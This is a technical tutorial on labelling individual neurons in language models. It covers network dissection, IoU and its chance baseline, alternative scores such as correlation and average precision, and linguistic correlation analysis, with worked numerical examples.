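In their 2018 LCA study, Dalvi and colleagues compared a translation model that reads sentences in both directions with a language model that reads from left to right. The language model's classifier came within 0.6 points of the translation model's on English part-of-speech tags, but was 4.1 points behind on semantic tags, which depend more on context. The larger gap on semantic tags fits the argument, but the two models also learned different tasks. On French word forms, the language model did better, with 90.1% against 88.0%.

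A left-to-right model also learns to predict the next word, so a unit in an upper layer that matches "determiner" may be responding to the likelihood that a noun comes next. This can be tested by giving each word the label of the word after it and scoring the unit again. If the score rises, the unit matches the next word's label better than the current word's. Busigin and Pinter measured at layer 30 of 32 to avoid the final layer, which reshapes the vectors for next-word prediction. Bondielli and colleagues also used layer 30 of their model.

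### Which numbers to read

The models in the LCA study were LSTMs, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a state vector forward. Each number in the state is a unit. The translation model had 2,000 units across two layers and two directions. In its first layer, the forward units depend only on earlier words and the backward units only on later ones, so units in the same layer can differ in which labels they could match.

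Transformers such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama have two main kinds of unit. The first is a coordinate of the residual stream, the vector that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. Most text studies call these coordinates neurons. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, coordinate 254 has largely the same value in layers 5 and 6. If it matches the concept "number" in both layers, the two matches are closer to a single finding than to separate ones.

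Feed-forward neurons are the second kind. Inside each layer, a feed-forward block expands the vector, usually to about four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The neurons are the numbers this function outputs. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

The choice of layer affects what a match can mean. Vectors in the embedding layer don't yet depend on the surrounding words, so a unit there can match a concept only through particular word forms. Ács and colleagues found that their accuracies across the 12 layers centred, on average, on about the sixth layer, and they used that layer for most of their comparisons. Middle layers are a sensible place to start, but storing and scoring every layer takes little space or compute.

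### Does a single coordinate mean anything?

In AlexNet, rotating the units into random mixtures removed most of the distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues found that partial rotations removed fewer. They also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, which gave scene recognition accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9% respectively. The rotated version was practically as useful for this task, although it was much harder to label.

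AlexNet applies a ReLU to its units, which may explain the result. For example, if two units have values 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. So a network with a ReLU can't replace its units with mixtures of them without changing what it computes.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested this explanation by repeating the rotation experiment on three image networks. Rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, which has a ReLU on the layer's output. It made no difference in a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, and it increased the number in a ConvNeXt network, which also has no ReLU there. Before rotation, the two networks without the ReLU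 had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50.

Feed-forward neurons and LSTM states are like AlexNet's units, since a nonlinear function acts on each one. Residual coordinates are more like those of the modified ResNet. The rest of the model reads the residual stream $x$ through weight matrices. For any such matrix $W$ and rotation $Q$, $Wx = (WQ^{\top})(Qx)$, because $Q^{\top}$ reverses $Q$. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights therefore gives the same model in different coordinates. Judging by the design alone, naming residual coordinates seems pointless, although some small operations, such as scaling individual coordinates during normalisation, do depend on the axes.

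Training seems to give the axes some significance anyway. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the stream has no preferred rotation before training, but that afterwards certain coordinates have statistics that differ systematically from the rest, though this doesn't imply that those coordinates have a meaning. The suspected cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales each weight's update separately. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also cites this explanation.

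*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of meaning. For each of 12 language models, de Varda and colleagues found the single residual coordinate that best correlated with a linguistic property, then measured the correlation on new examples. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. The properties included grammatical correctness, membership of a category such as "insects", and people's ratings of how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original coordinates did better on every type of property, but by only 0.018 to 0.054 in average correlation, and not in every model. When they searched for the best possible rotation, its axes did far better than the original ones in all 12 models.

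*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict even this modest preference, but its tests could easily miss a preference as weak as the one de Varda and colleagues measured. It compares nine separately trained copies of a small model, Pythia-70m, and finds that the rotation converting one copy's residual vectors into another's looks like a random draw from all possible rotations. Part of the evidence is that the rotation's distance from the identity matrix is within 0.1% of $\sqrt{2d}$, the expected value for a random rotation in $d$ dimensions. But this measurement can barely distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the same meaningful axes that leaves one axis in place, which lies at a distance of $\sqrt{2d-2}$. For the model's 512 coordinates, the two distances are 32.00 and 31.97. The rotation's eigenvalues also fit a random draw, but those of a large reordering would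 usually be spread almost as evenly.

Feed-forward neurons are therefore the better choice for dissection when researchers can access them. For residual coordinates, it's worth repeating the original rotation experiment on the model being studied. This takes one matrix multiplication on the stored activations. If randomly rotated coordinates pass the IoU cut-off as often as the real ones, researchers can learn little about the units from their labels.

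### Turning activations into a mask

Network dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it in 0.5% of positions. On GUM, this would give every unit about 1,261 active tokens, whether it responds to all nouns or outputs only noise.

A fixed cut-off for all units preserves differences in firing rate, but it makes sense only if the units share a scale. LSTM states always lie between −1 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 is at least comparable across units. Residual coordinates are unbounded, so the same cut-off could mark most tokens for one coordinate and none for another.

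Mu and Andreas counted every activation above zero as active, which is natural after a ReLU. Bondielli and colleagues use the same rule for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, most of which are zero on any given token. The rule is less suited to residual coordinates, where zero has no special meaning and a coordinate centred on it would count as active on about half of all tokens. It is also less suited to the feed-forward neurons in Llama models, whose outputs can be large and negative because each is the product of two numbers, one of which can have either sign.

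Whichever rule researchers use, they should set the threshold on word-level values, after combining subwords, and inspect the extreme tokens before that. De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their models the first token of the input, and sometimes a final punctuation mark, had vectors orders of magnitude larger than the others, and they excluded these tokens. Keeping them could ruin the masks when each unit has its own threshold. If a researcher feeds GUM to a model one sentence at a time, first tokens make up 5.7% of the corpus, more than ten times the 0.5% that pass the threshold. The mask for a coordinate with huge values on first tokens would then contain only first words.

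### Units that use both signs

All three rules ignore large negative activations. In the LCA study's translation model, unit 1902 responds to verbs. In a sentence that begins "Supports the efforts of the Libyan authorities", it has a strongly positive activation on "Supports" and a strongly negative one on "misappropriated" later on. Dalvi and colleagues describe it as positive for third-person singular present verbs and negative for past-tense verbs. ("Misappropriated" is a participle in this sentence, so the unit may be responding to the "-ed" form more than to tense.)

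An upper threshold captures only "Supports". The unit would get the label "third-person present verb", which is correct but omits its response to past forms. If the threshold separated present and past forms perfectly and the two were equally common, the unit's IoU with a concept covering both would be 0.5, although the unit responds to every token the concept covers.

One remedy is to threshold the absolute value. The mask then covers both groups and the IoU rises to 1, but the label no longer shows that the unit distinguishes them. For unit 1902 it is better to make two masks, one from the highest activations and one from the lowest, and label each separately. This also works for units whose values don't centre on zero, since the lowest 0.5% is well defined wherever the centre lies. However, it doubles the number of comparisons, so more matches will arise by chance.

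Neither remedy suits unit 1903 in the same model, whose activation is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Two masks would yield the labels "early in the sentence" and "late in the sentence" but miss the steady rise between them. A correlation between the activation and the word's position describes this unit better than any yes-or-no mask.

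## Computing the overlap between a neuron and a concept, and reading the score

Once every word has a label and every unit is marked as firing or not firing on that word, scoring a unit takes three counts. Judging whether the score is high is harder, because the 0.04 cut-off that Bau and colleagues used for images can, on text, let through units unrelated to a concept and exclude units that fire only on that concept.

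### Three counts

Call a token a hit if the unit fires on it and it carries the concept. A false alarm is a token on which the unit fires although it lacks the concept, and a miss is a token that carries the concept although the unit doesn't fire on it. With $H$ hits, $F$ false alarms and $M$ misses over the whole corpus,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{H}{H+F+M}$$

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula at the token level to rank a language model's units for a concept. The formula leaves out tokens that are in neither mask, so a unit can't score well for a rare concept just by being inactive on most of the text.

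Precision is $H/(H+F)$, the share of the unit's active tokens that carry the concept. (Purity, a score for clusters of words, is the same calculation with a cluster in place of the active tokens.) Recall is $H/(H+M)$, the share of the concept's tokens on which the unit fires. The F1-score combines the two as $2H/(2H+F+M)$, and a little algebra gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

An F1 of 0.5 is therefore an IoU of 0.33, so a cut-off for one score is wrong for the other.

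Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" relative to the definitions above, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, not the other way round. The one metric that never fell in their test with false labels was therefore precision in the usual sense, which they call "recall".

### Ceiling and chance

A unit's firing rate $q$ is the share of tokens on which it exceeds its threshold. A concept's base rate $p$ is the share of tokens that carry it. The two masks can't share more tokens than the smaller one contains, and together they cover at least as many as the larger one, so

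$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

Chance also produces some overlap. If a unit fires without regard to the concept, a share $p$ of its active tokens will carry the concept anyway, because a share $p$ of all tokens do. The masks then share $pq$ of the corpus and together cover $p+q-pq$, so the expected score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* that this is the exact expected value when the two masks are independent of each other and the positions within each mask are independent too. Biologists use the same ratio to measure how often two species live in the same places.

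Take an invented corpus of 100,000 tokens, of which 20,000 are nouns, and three invented units:

| Unit | Active tokens | Nouns among them | Precision | Recall | IoU | Ceiling | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare noun unit | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated unit | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Frequent noun unit | 20,000 | 14,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

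The rare noun unit fires only on nouns, but because it fires on just 0.5% of tokens, the rate used in network dissection, its highest possible score is below the 0.04 cut-off. The unrelated unit passes easily. Any unit that fires on at least 4.8% of tokens will on average pass the cut-off for "noun" by chance.

This hardly matters for images, because the chance score can't exceed $q$. Bau and colleagues set $q$ at 0.5%, so their cut-off is at least eight times the chance score for every concept. Text researchers lose that margin if they raise the firing rate to suit common concepts. For example, a residual coordinate that is active on half of all tokens with a threshold at zero has a chance score of 0.17 for nouns.

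Chung and colleagues subtract the expected score from the observed one, so zero means no association and a negative value means that the masks tend to overlap less than expected by chance. This gives the unrelated unit 0 and the frequent noun unit 0.43, but the rare noun unit still gets only 0.02 because its ceiling is so low. Dividing the result by the difference between ceiling and chance would give the three units 1, 0 and 0.48 in the order of the table. But a unit that fires on a single noun in the corpus would also get 1. It is safer to report the IoU together with $p$, $q$ and precision, from which a reader can compute the other scores.

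Another remedy is to set the threshold separately for each concept, so that the unit fires as often as the concept occurs. The highest possible score is then 1, and precision equals recall. For the rare noun unit, this would show whether the next 19,500 tokens in order of activation are nouns too. But the unit then has a different mask and a different chance score for each concept, so the raw scores in its row of the table can't be compared directly. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also inflates the score, unless the researcher measures it again on held-out text.

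A significance test doesn't show whether a match is strong. The chance score of the unrelated unit has a standard deviation of only about 0.0017, because the two masks together cover 36,000 tokens. A score of 0.12 would therefore be five standard deviations above chance, even though the unit would fire on only 21.4% of nouns instead of 20%. The real uncertainty is larger than this, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent draws.

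### Which text goes into the count

Suppose a corpus of running text contains 100 names of months, and a unit fires on 80 of them and on 300 other tokens. Its IoU is $80/(100+300)$, or 0.20.

Suppose the researcher instead builds a balanced sample from all 100 month tokens and 100 tokens drawn at random from the rest. The unit fires on 300 of the 99,900 other tokens, so we expect it to fire on 0.3 of the 100 in the sample. Its IoU is now $80/100.3$, or 0.80. The score rises, with the same unit and threshold, because the sample leaves out nearly all the tokens on which the unit could fire wrongly.

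Keeping only the sentences that contain a month has almost the same effect. If each sentence has 20 tokens, the sample has 1,900 tokens that are not months. If false alarms are spread evenly, we expect about six among those tokens, which gives an IoU of 0.76.

A balanced sample takes little work to label, so it is useful for comparing recall across units. But the IoU on that sample doesn't measure how the unit behaves on ordinary text, where only 21% of the unit's active tokens are months. Bau and colleagues call their score comparable across networks, which is fair when every network processes the same images and the units fire at the same rate. Scores from two text studies are comparable only if the concept is about equally common in both corpora.

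Rare concepts also make the score less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive margins of error for several scores. For IoU, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(H+F+M)}}$$

of the true one. The month unit has 400 tokens in at least one mask, so at 95% confidence the margin is 0.07. To cover 1,000 candidate concepts at once, we divide $\delta$ by 1,000, and the margin grows to 0.12. The concept with the best measured score then has a true score within twice that margin of the best available one. These bounds hold for any true score, which makes them loose. The ordinary binomial formula gives about 0.04 for a single concept.

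Yan and colleagues also simulated a concept found on one input in a thousand, with a unit that fired on 5% of inputs and caught 90% of the concept. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, recall was much less reliable than precision or IoU, because recall depends only on the few inputs that carry the concept, whereas IoU also uses every input on which the unit fires. The IoU estimates were precise, but the true IoU was only 0.018.

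Their margins assume independent inputs, and a hundred month names from ten articles provide less information than a hundred from separate articles. Yan and colleagues also propose drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement and labeling the unit on each. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A unit that gets "month" every time has a stable label, while one that alternates between "month" and "date" keeps both. They tested this on images. For text, it would make sense to resample whole documents instead of single tokens.

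### What the score measures on a sequence

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes IoU in image work as a measure of spatial alignment, or how well the region where a unit is active matches the region containing the concept. The formula ignores position, but on images a medium score often means that the unit is active on the right object and only the outline of the active region is wrong.

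On text, a medium score usually means the unit misses some of the concept's words or fires on other words. IoU on a sequence therefore measures agreement between two classifications of the same tokens and shows little about how accurately a unit locates something.

For names and phrases of several words, researchers can compute IoU by counting either tokens or whole spans. Counting tokens gives long names more weight. Suppose a text has 60 place names of one word and 40 of three words, or 180 tokens in all if each word is one token. A unit that fires on every word of the long names and on nothing else has an IoU of 120/180, or 0.67, by token and 40/100, or 0.40, by span. A unit that fires on all the short names and on nothing else scores 0.33 by token and 0.60 by span.

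To count entities, the researcher also has to decide when a name counts as found and what counts as one false alarm. A lenient rule could require activity on at least one word of the name, and a strict rule on all of them. The unit that fires only on the second word of each two-word name scores 1 under the lenient rule and 0 under the strict one. A false alarm could be, for instance, an unbroken run of active tokens outside any name. The chance formula no longer applies. Under the lenient rule, a unit that fires at random on 20% of tokens finds 49% of three-word names. Token counts are the simpler default, and entity counts are worth adding when a low score might come from units that fire on only part of a name.

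Repeated words cause a more serious problem. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 tokens are determiners and 6,000 of those are "the". A unit that fires on every "the" and nothing else scores 0.60 for "determiner", against a chance score of 0.04. This mainly affects classes with few distinct words. A unit that fires on a single noun scores close to zero for "noun", since no one noun makes up much of the class.

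Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, observe a similar effect in trained classifiers. Much part-of-speech data consists of closed classes such as pronouns and determiners, so memorising words helps a classifier a lot. To check a single unit for this, we compute recall separately for each word type and average the results, so that "the" counts no more than "every". With 20 determiner types in the corpus, the unit's recall falls from 0.60 to 0.05. If we leave "the" out of the corpus and score the unit again, its IoU falls to zero.

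### Scores that use the activation itself

All the scores so far depend on a threshold. Several alternatives use the raw activations.

Probeless, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, is a difference of means. It takes a unit's average activation on tokens with the concept and subtracts its average on the other tokens:

$$D = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

For an attribute with several values, such as singular, dual and plural, it adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of values. The method needs no training and is very fast, and Fan and colleagues found that, of the ranking methods they compared, its top units overlap most with those of the others. Its weakness is that it doesn't correct for scale, so a unit whose values are ten times larger gets a difference ten times larger, however noisy the unit is.

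Correlation corrects for scale. When the concept is a yes-or-no label and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation over all tokens, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When a researcher ranks units for one concept, $p$ is constant, so correlation differs from Probeless only in dividing by $\sigma$. When a researcher compares concepts for one unit, $\sigma$ is constant, and correlation differs from Probeless because the square root lowers the scores of rare concepts. Correlation is sensitive to outliers, so first tokens with enormous activations should be excluded. It also misses units that use both signs, such as verb unit 1902, whose correlation with "verb" could be near zero.

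To compute average precision, we sort the tokens from highest to lowest activation. At each token that carries the concept, we compute the precision of the list so far, then average these values. If the concept is months and its three tokens rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, and their average is 0.92. This method uses every possible threshold instead of choosing one. If a unit's activations put the tokens in random order, the average precision is about $p$.

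AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it, with ties counting half. Its chance value is 0.5 for any concept.

The choice of text affects these scores differently. The table below gives each score for the month unit, assuming its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

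| Score | Running text | Equal numbers of months and other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The difference of means and AUROC are the same on both samples because both measure false alarms as a share of the tokens without the concept. In running text that share is tiny (300 of 99,900), so neither score reflects that false alarms outnumber hits almost four to one. If the unit had no false alarms, its AUROC on running text would still be 0.90, while its IoU would rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

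### Which scores notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues check for this kind of weakness with two tests. The extra-label test doubles a concept's size with false labels, which simulates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog unit. The missing-label test removes a random half of the correct labels, which simulates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

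The tests cover real units in eight vision and language settings, and simulated units that match their concept perfectly. Each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 over 90% of the time in every test. Of 18 metrics, only IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and one form of average precision pass.

In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known function, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored every unit against every candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. The table gives the results for the main metrics. The two middle columns show how often the score fell for real units.

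| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes | 0.87 |
| Average precision, label predicts unit | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes | 0.81 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no | 0.80 |
| AUROC, unit predicts label | 52.8% | 100.0% | no | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no | 0.72 |
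| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | no | 0.70 |
| Average precision, unit predicts label | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline | 0.69 |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | no | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no | 0.66 |

The failures follow from the formulas. Removing half of a rare concept's labels at random barely changes the average activation on either the labeled tokens or the rest, so the difference of means barely changes. Correlation falls by about 29%, because the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ shrinks. This weakness affects the choice between concepts for one unit. Antverg and Belinkov designed Probeless to rank units for a fixed concept, and the weakness doesn't show that it does this badly.

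Average precision appears twice because the unit and the label can swap roles. The form that passes treats the label as the prediction and the unit's thresholded activity as the truth. With yes-or-no labels and a unit that rarely fires, this form roughly equals precision times recall, so it is similar to IoU. The usual form, in which the unit's activation predicts the label, fails only for simulated units whose concept covers half of all inputs. For these units, doubling the number of positive labels makes every input positive, so any ordering of the inputs gets a perfect score.

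The last row shows that correlation, which passes both tests on a uniform sample, fails both on a top-and-random sample. Top-and-random sampling takes half of its examples from a unit's highest activations and half at random, and some well-known work on language models has used it to save labelling costs. The sample in this experiment had 25 examples from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, so it contained very few of the inputs on which a broad label would be wrong.

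Correlation is probably the best single score to add to IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that metrics with a threshold do slightly worse because thresholding discards information and no single threshold suits every unit. Cosine similarity does nearly as well as correlation, but it changes when a constant is added to a unit's activation, so it suits residual coordinates that aren't centred on zero poorly. The ranking on known units is weaker evidence than the two tests, since output units may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers want to label. The tests are also easy to pass. The "the" unit would pass them for "determiner", because randomly removing or adding labels lowers its IoU too.

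### Scoring whole sentences

Two studies from 2020 scored units on whole sentences or sentence pairs, with different scores and different problems.

Mu and Andreas scored the 1,024 units just before the output of their language inference model, which predicts whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their concepts included words, parts of speech, and the share of words the two sentences have in common, divided into four levels. They kept only units active on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs and combined concepts into formulas, as they had for the "bullring" unit.

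Many of the resulting labels describe shortcuts. One unit is active when the second sentence contains a word such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", which often appear in training examples labeled "contradiction". Another responds when "man" appears in the first sentence but not the second, and a third responds to sentence pairs that share most of their words.

Of Mu and Andreas's four example units, those three have IoUs between 0.12 and 0.24. The fourth scores 0.586, and they describe its meaning as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which must be true of nearly all pairs. If it is true of 95% of them and the unit is active on 60%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.58. These rates are guesses, but they show how a unit can get the highest score of the four even if its activity is unrelated to its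 formula.

Mu and Andreas also compared each unit's IoU with the model's accuracy on the inputs where the unit is active. For their image classifier, the correlation was 0.31, so the model did better when well-explained units were active. For the language model, it was −0.60. Their explanation is that only shallow rules can be written as short formulas about words, so a well-explained unit relies on a shortcut. This is plausible given the examples. However, IoU also depends on how often a unit fires, and the correlation doesn't separate this effect from how well the formula fits.

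The search can also miss the best formula because it extends only the ten best candidates at each step. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, between 10% and 40% of formulas found this way on images are not optimal when concepts overlap. Word concepts overlap constantly, since every sentence pair contains many words.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, scored units by average precision, which doesn't require a threshold on activations. They collected sentences for 1,641 concepts, each a particular meaning of a word in WordNet, such as "chair" as a seat or as a professor's post. Each concept has 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that don't. They used a unit's highest activation anywhere in a sentence as its value for that sentence, so that sentences of different lengths could be compared.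 Units with high average precision count as experts for the concept.

In RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT with 221,184 such units, almost every ordinary concept had an expert with an average precision above 0.90. At a cut-off of 0.95, the median concept had seven experts. Most experts were in the expanding layer of the feed-forward block. In GPT-2 large, this layer supplied experts for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the layer that prepares the inputs to attention. That supports the case for feed-forward neurons, although the expanding layer also has a third more units.

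Those figures are less impressive than they look because, for 1,344 of the concepts, the sentences without the concept don't contain the word. A unit that only detects the form "chair" would get a perfect score for "chair as a seat". For the other 297 concepts, which Suau and colleagues call homographs, both sets of sentences contain the word and only its meaning differs. The best experts for homographs range from excellent to poor. At the strictest cut-offs, RoBERTa-large has experts for 14.7% of the ordinary concepts (cut-off 0.997) and 5.1% of the homographs, even though the homograph cut-off is lower (0.985). Suau and colleagues suggest that distinguishing between meanings of the same word may require sets of units.

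The balanced sets also raise the scores. Suppose a unit is active on every sentence that contains the concept and on 1% of those that don't. If the set has equal numbers of each, 99% of the sentences that activate the unit contain the concept. If only one sentence in a thousand contains the concept, as might happen on ordinary text, that share falls to 9%.

Suau and colleagues offer evidence that experts affect what a model writes. They held the top experts for "bird" at a fixed high value while GPT-2 large continued "Once upon a time". With 40 experts, the text didn't mention birds. With 60 it mentioned sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into repetitions of "bird". These are single examples, but they suggest that the ranking finds units that matter for the word, whether or not they represent its meaning.

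Taking a unit's maximum activation over each sentence discards which tokens it fired on. Suppose each of the 100 months in the invented corpus is in a different sentence, in a four-word date such as "on 3 May 1866". A unit fires on 80 of the months and on all 300 other words in these dates. Its token-level IoU for "month" is 0.20, but its sentence-level IoU is 1 because it is active in exactly the sentences that contain a month. The unit responds to dates, which token labels would show with an IoU of 0.95 for "date".

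The maximum also depends on sentence length and ignores strong negative activations. If a coordinate always has a huge value on the first token, the maximum is that value for every sentence, so the coordinate can't distinguish any concept. A researcher can easily fix some of these problems by recording which token produced the maximum, then checking whether the expert for "chair" is active on "chair" or on the "table" three words later.

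## Ranking neurons with a trained classifier: linguistic correlation analysis

An overlap score can miss a concept that a model spreads over many units. Suppose five units each fire on a different fifth of the nouns in a corpus and on nothing else. Each has an IoU of 0.2 with "noun", but the sum of their activations separates nouns from other words perfectly.

Thresholds also discard information when a unit's activations differ only slightly between words. If a unit is on average 0.4 standard deviations more active on nouns than on other words, and half the words are nouns, the best threshold classifies 58% of all words correctly. With 100 such units whose noise is independent, a threshold on their average activation classifies 98% correctly.

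A classifier that takes all the units as input can find such combinations. Dalvi and colleagues' linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) trains such a classifier to predict a word's label, then ranks the units by the size of their weights.

### The classifier and its penalties

The first step is to run the model over labelled text and store a vector $z_i$ of activations for each word $x_i$. The model itself stays fixed. The classifier is a logistic regression, which has one weight per unit for every tag. To score a word for tag $l$, it multiplies each activation by the tag's weight for that unit and adds up the results. Writing $\theta_l$ for the tag's weights, the scores turn into probabilities as follows:

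$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

For example, a word that scores 2 for "noun", 1 for "verb" and 0 for "determiner" gets probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss, where $l_i$ is the word's correct tag:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

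The first term is low when the correct tags get high probabilities. The example word adds 0.41 to it if "noun" is correct and 1.41 if "verb" is. The other two terms are penalties on the weights. The L1 penalty is $\lambda_1$ times the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 penalty is $\lambda_2$ times the sum of their squares. Statisticians call the combination of these two penalties an elastic net.

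The L1 penalty grows at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, even when the weight is small, so only units that improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty keep a sizeable weight. The L2 penalty is tiny for small weights but grows quickly for large ones, so it favours many moderate weights over a few large ones.

The difference between the L1 and L2 penalties matters most when units duplicate each other. Suppose two units are exact copies and the classifier needs a total weight of 4 on them. The L1 penalty is $4\lambda_1$ however they share the weight, so with L1 alone, one copy could get zero weight and look irrelevant. The L2 penalty is $16\lambda_2$ if one copy has all the weight, but $8\lambda_2$ if each has 2, so adding it makes the copies share the weight equally. Sajjad and colleagues describe earlier studies that used only one of the penalties, either L1 to find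 a few specialised units or L2 to find groups. Dalvi and colleagues used both because they expected a model to contain both specialised units and groups.

They chose the penalties by trying nine values of each on English part-of-speech tags. Without penalties, the classifier tagged 94.0% of words correctly. Setting $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 lowered this to 82.8%, whereas the same value of $\lambda_2$ lowered it only to 93.7%. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.1, accuracy was 14.3% whatever the value of $\lambda_2$, presumably because every weight was zero and every word got the most common tag.

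Dalvi and colleagues chose $10^{-5}$ for both penalties, which gave 93.4% accuracy in this search, and used those values in all their experiments. At that setting, removing the L2 penalty changes accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the penalty may have done little to spread weight over groups of similar units.

### From weights to a ranking

For a single tag, the ranking orders units by absolute weight. Ranking units for a set of tags takes another step because each tag has its own weights. Dalvi and colleagues use each tag's weight mass, the sum of its absolute weights, as follows.

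1. Start with a small percentage $p$ and an empty list.
2. For each tag, take its top units until their absolute weights add up to at least $p$% of the tag's weight mass.
3. Add these units to the end of the list, leaving out any that are already on it.
4. Increase $p$ and repeat from step 2 until $p$ reaches 100.

Here are invented weights for four units and two tags, each tag with a weight mass of 10. The classifier has other tags too, because with only two, their columns would contain the same weights with opposite signs and give the same ranking.

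| Unit | "Month" | "Noun" | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| B | −3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Let $p$ increase in steps of 20.

- At 20%, unit A is enough for "month" and unit D for "noun", so both join the list.
- At 40%, A still covers "month" with 60% of its mass, and D covers "noun" with exactly 40%. No unit joins.
- At 60%, "noun" needs its second unit, B, which joins the list.
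- At 80%, "month" needs A and B, while "noun" needs D, B and C. Unit C joins last.

The final order is A and D, then B, then C. Ranking by the sum of absolute weights would put B ahead of D, although B isn't the top unit for either tag. The algorithm adds every tag's top unit at the first step, however rare the tag is. It doesn't order units added at the same step, so with 44 part-of-speech tags, up to 44 units can tie for first place.

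Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, compared this procedure with choosing units by weight magnitude alone. They kept 20% of BERT's units and set the rest to zero. Selecting units tag by tag, as the procedure does, made a considerable difference. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy was 90.2% with the procedure and 67.9% with the largest weights. For semantic tags, choosing by weight magnitude did slightly worse than choosing at random (61.6% against 64.3%).

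### Accuracy in the translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues trained their LSTM translation models on United Nations documents for English and French, and on IWSLT data, from an annual speech-translation competition, for German. Their language models used the source side of the same texts. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, with that of a lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag, and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall:

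| Labels | Lookup | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

The paper's text says the classifiers outperform the lookup except for the language model on French parts of speech. Its figures show that the translation model also scores 1.5 points below the lookup on French morphology. A ranking from that classifier is hard to interpret because its 2,000 units predict the tags less well than a word list does.

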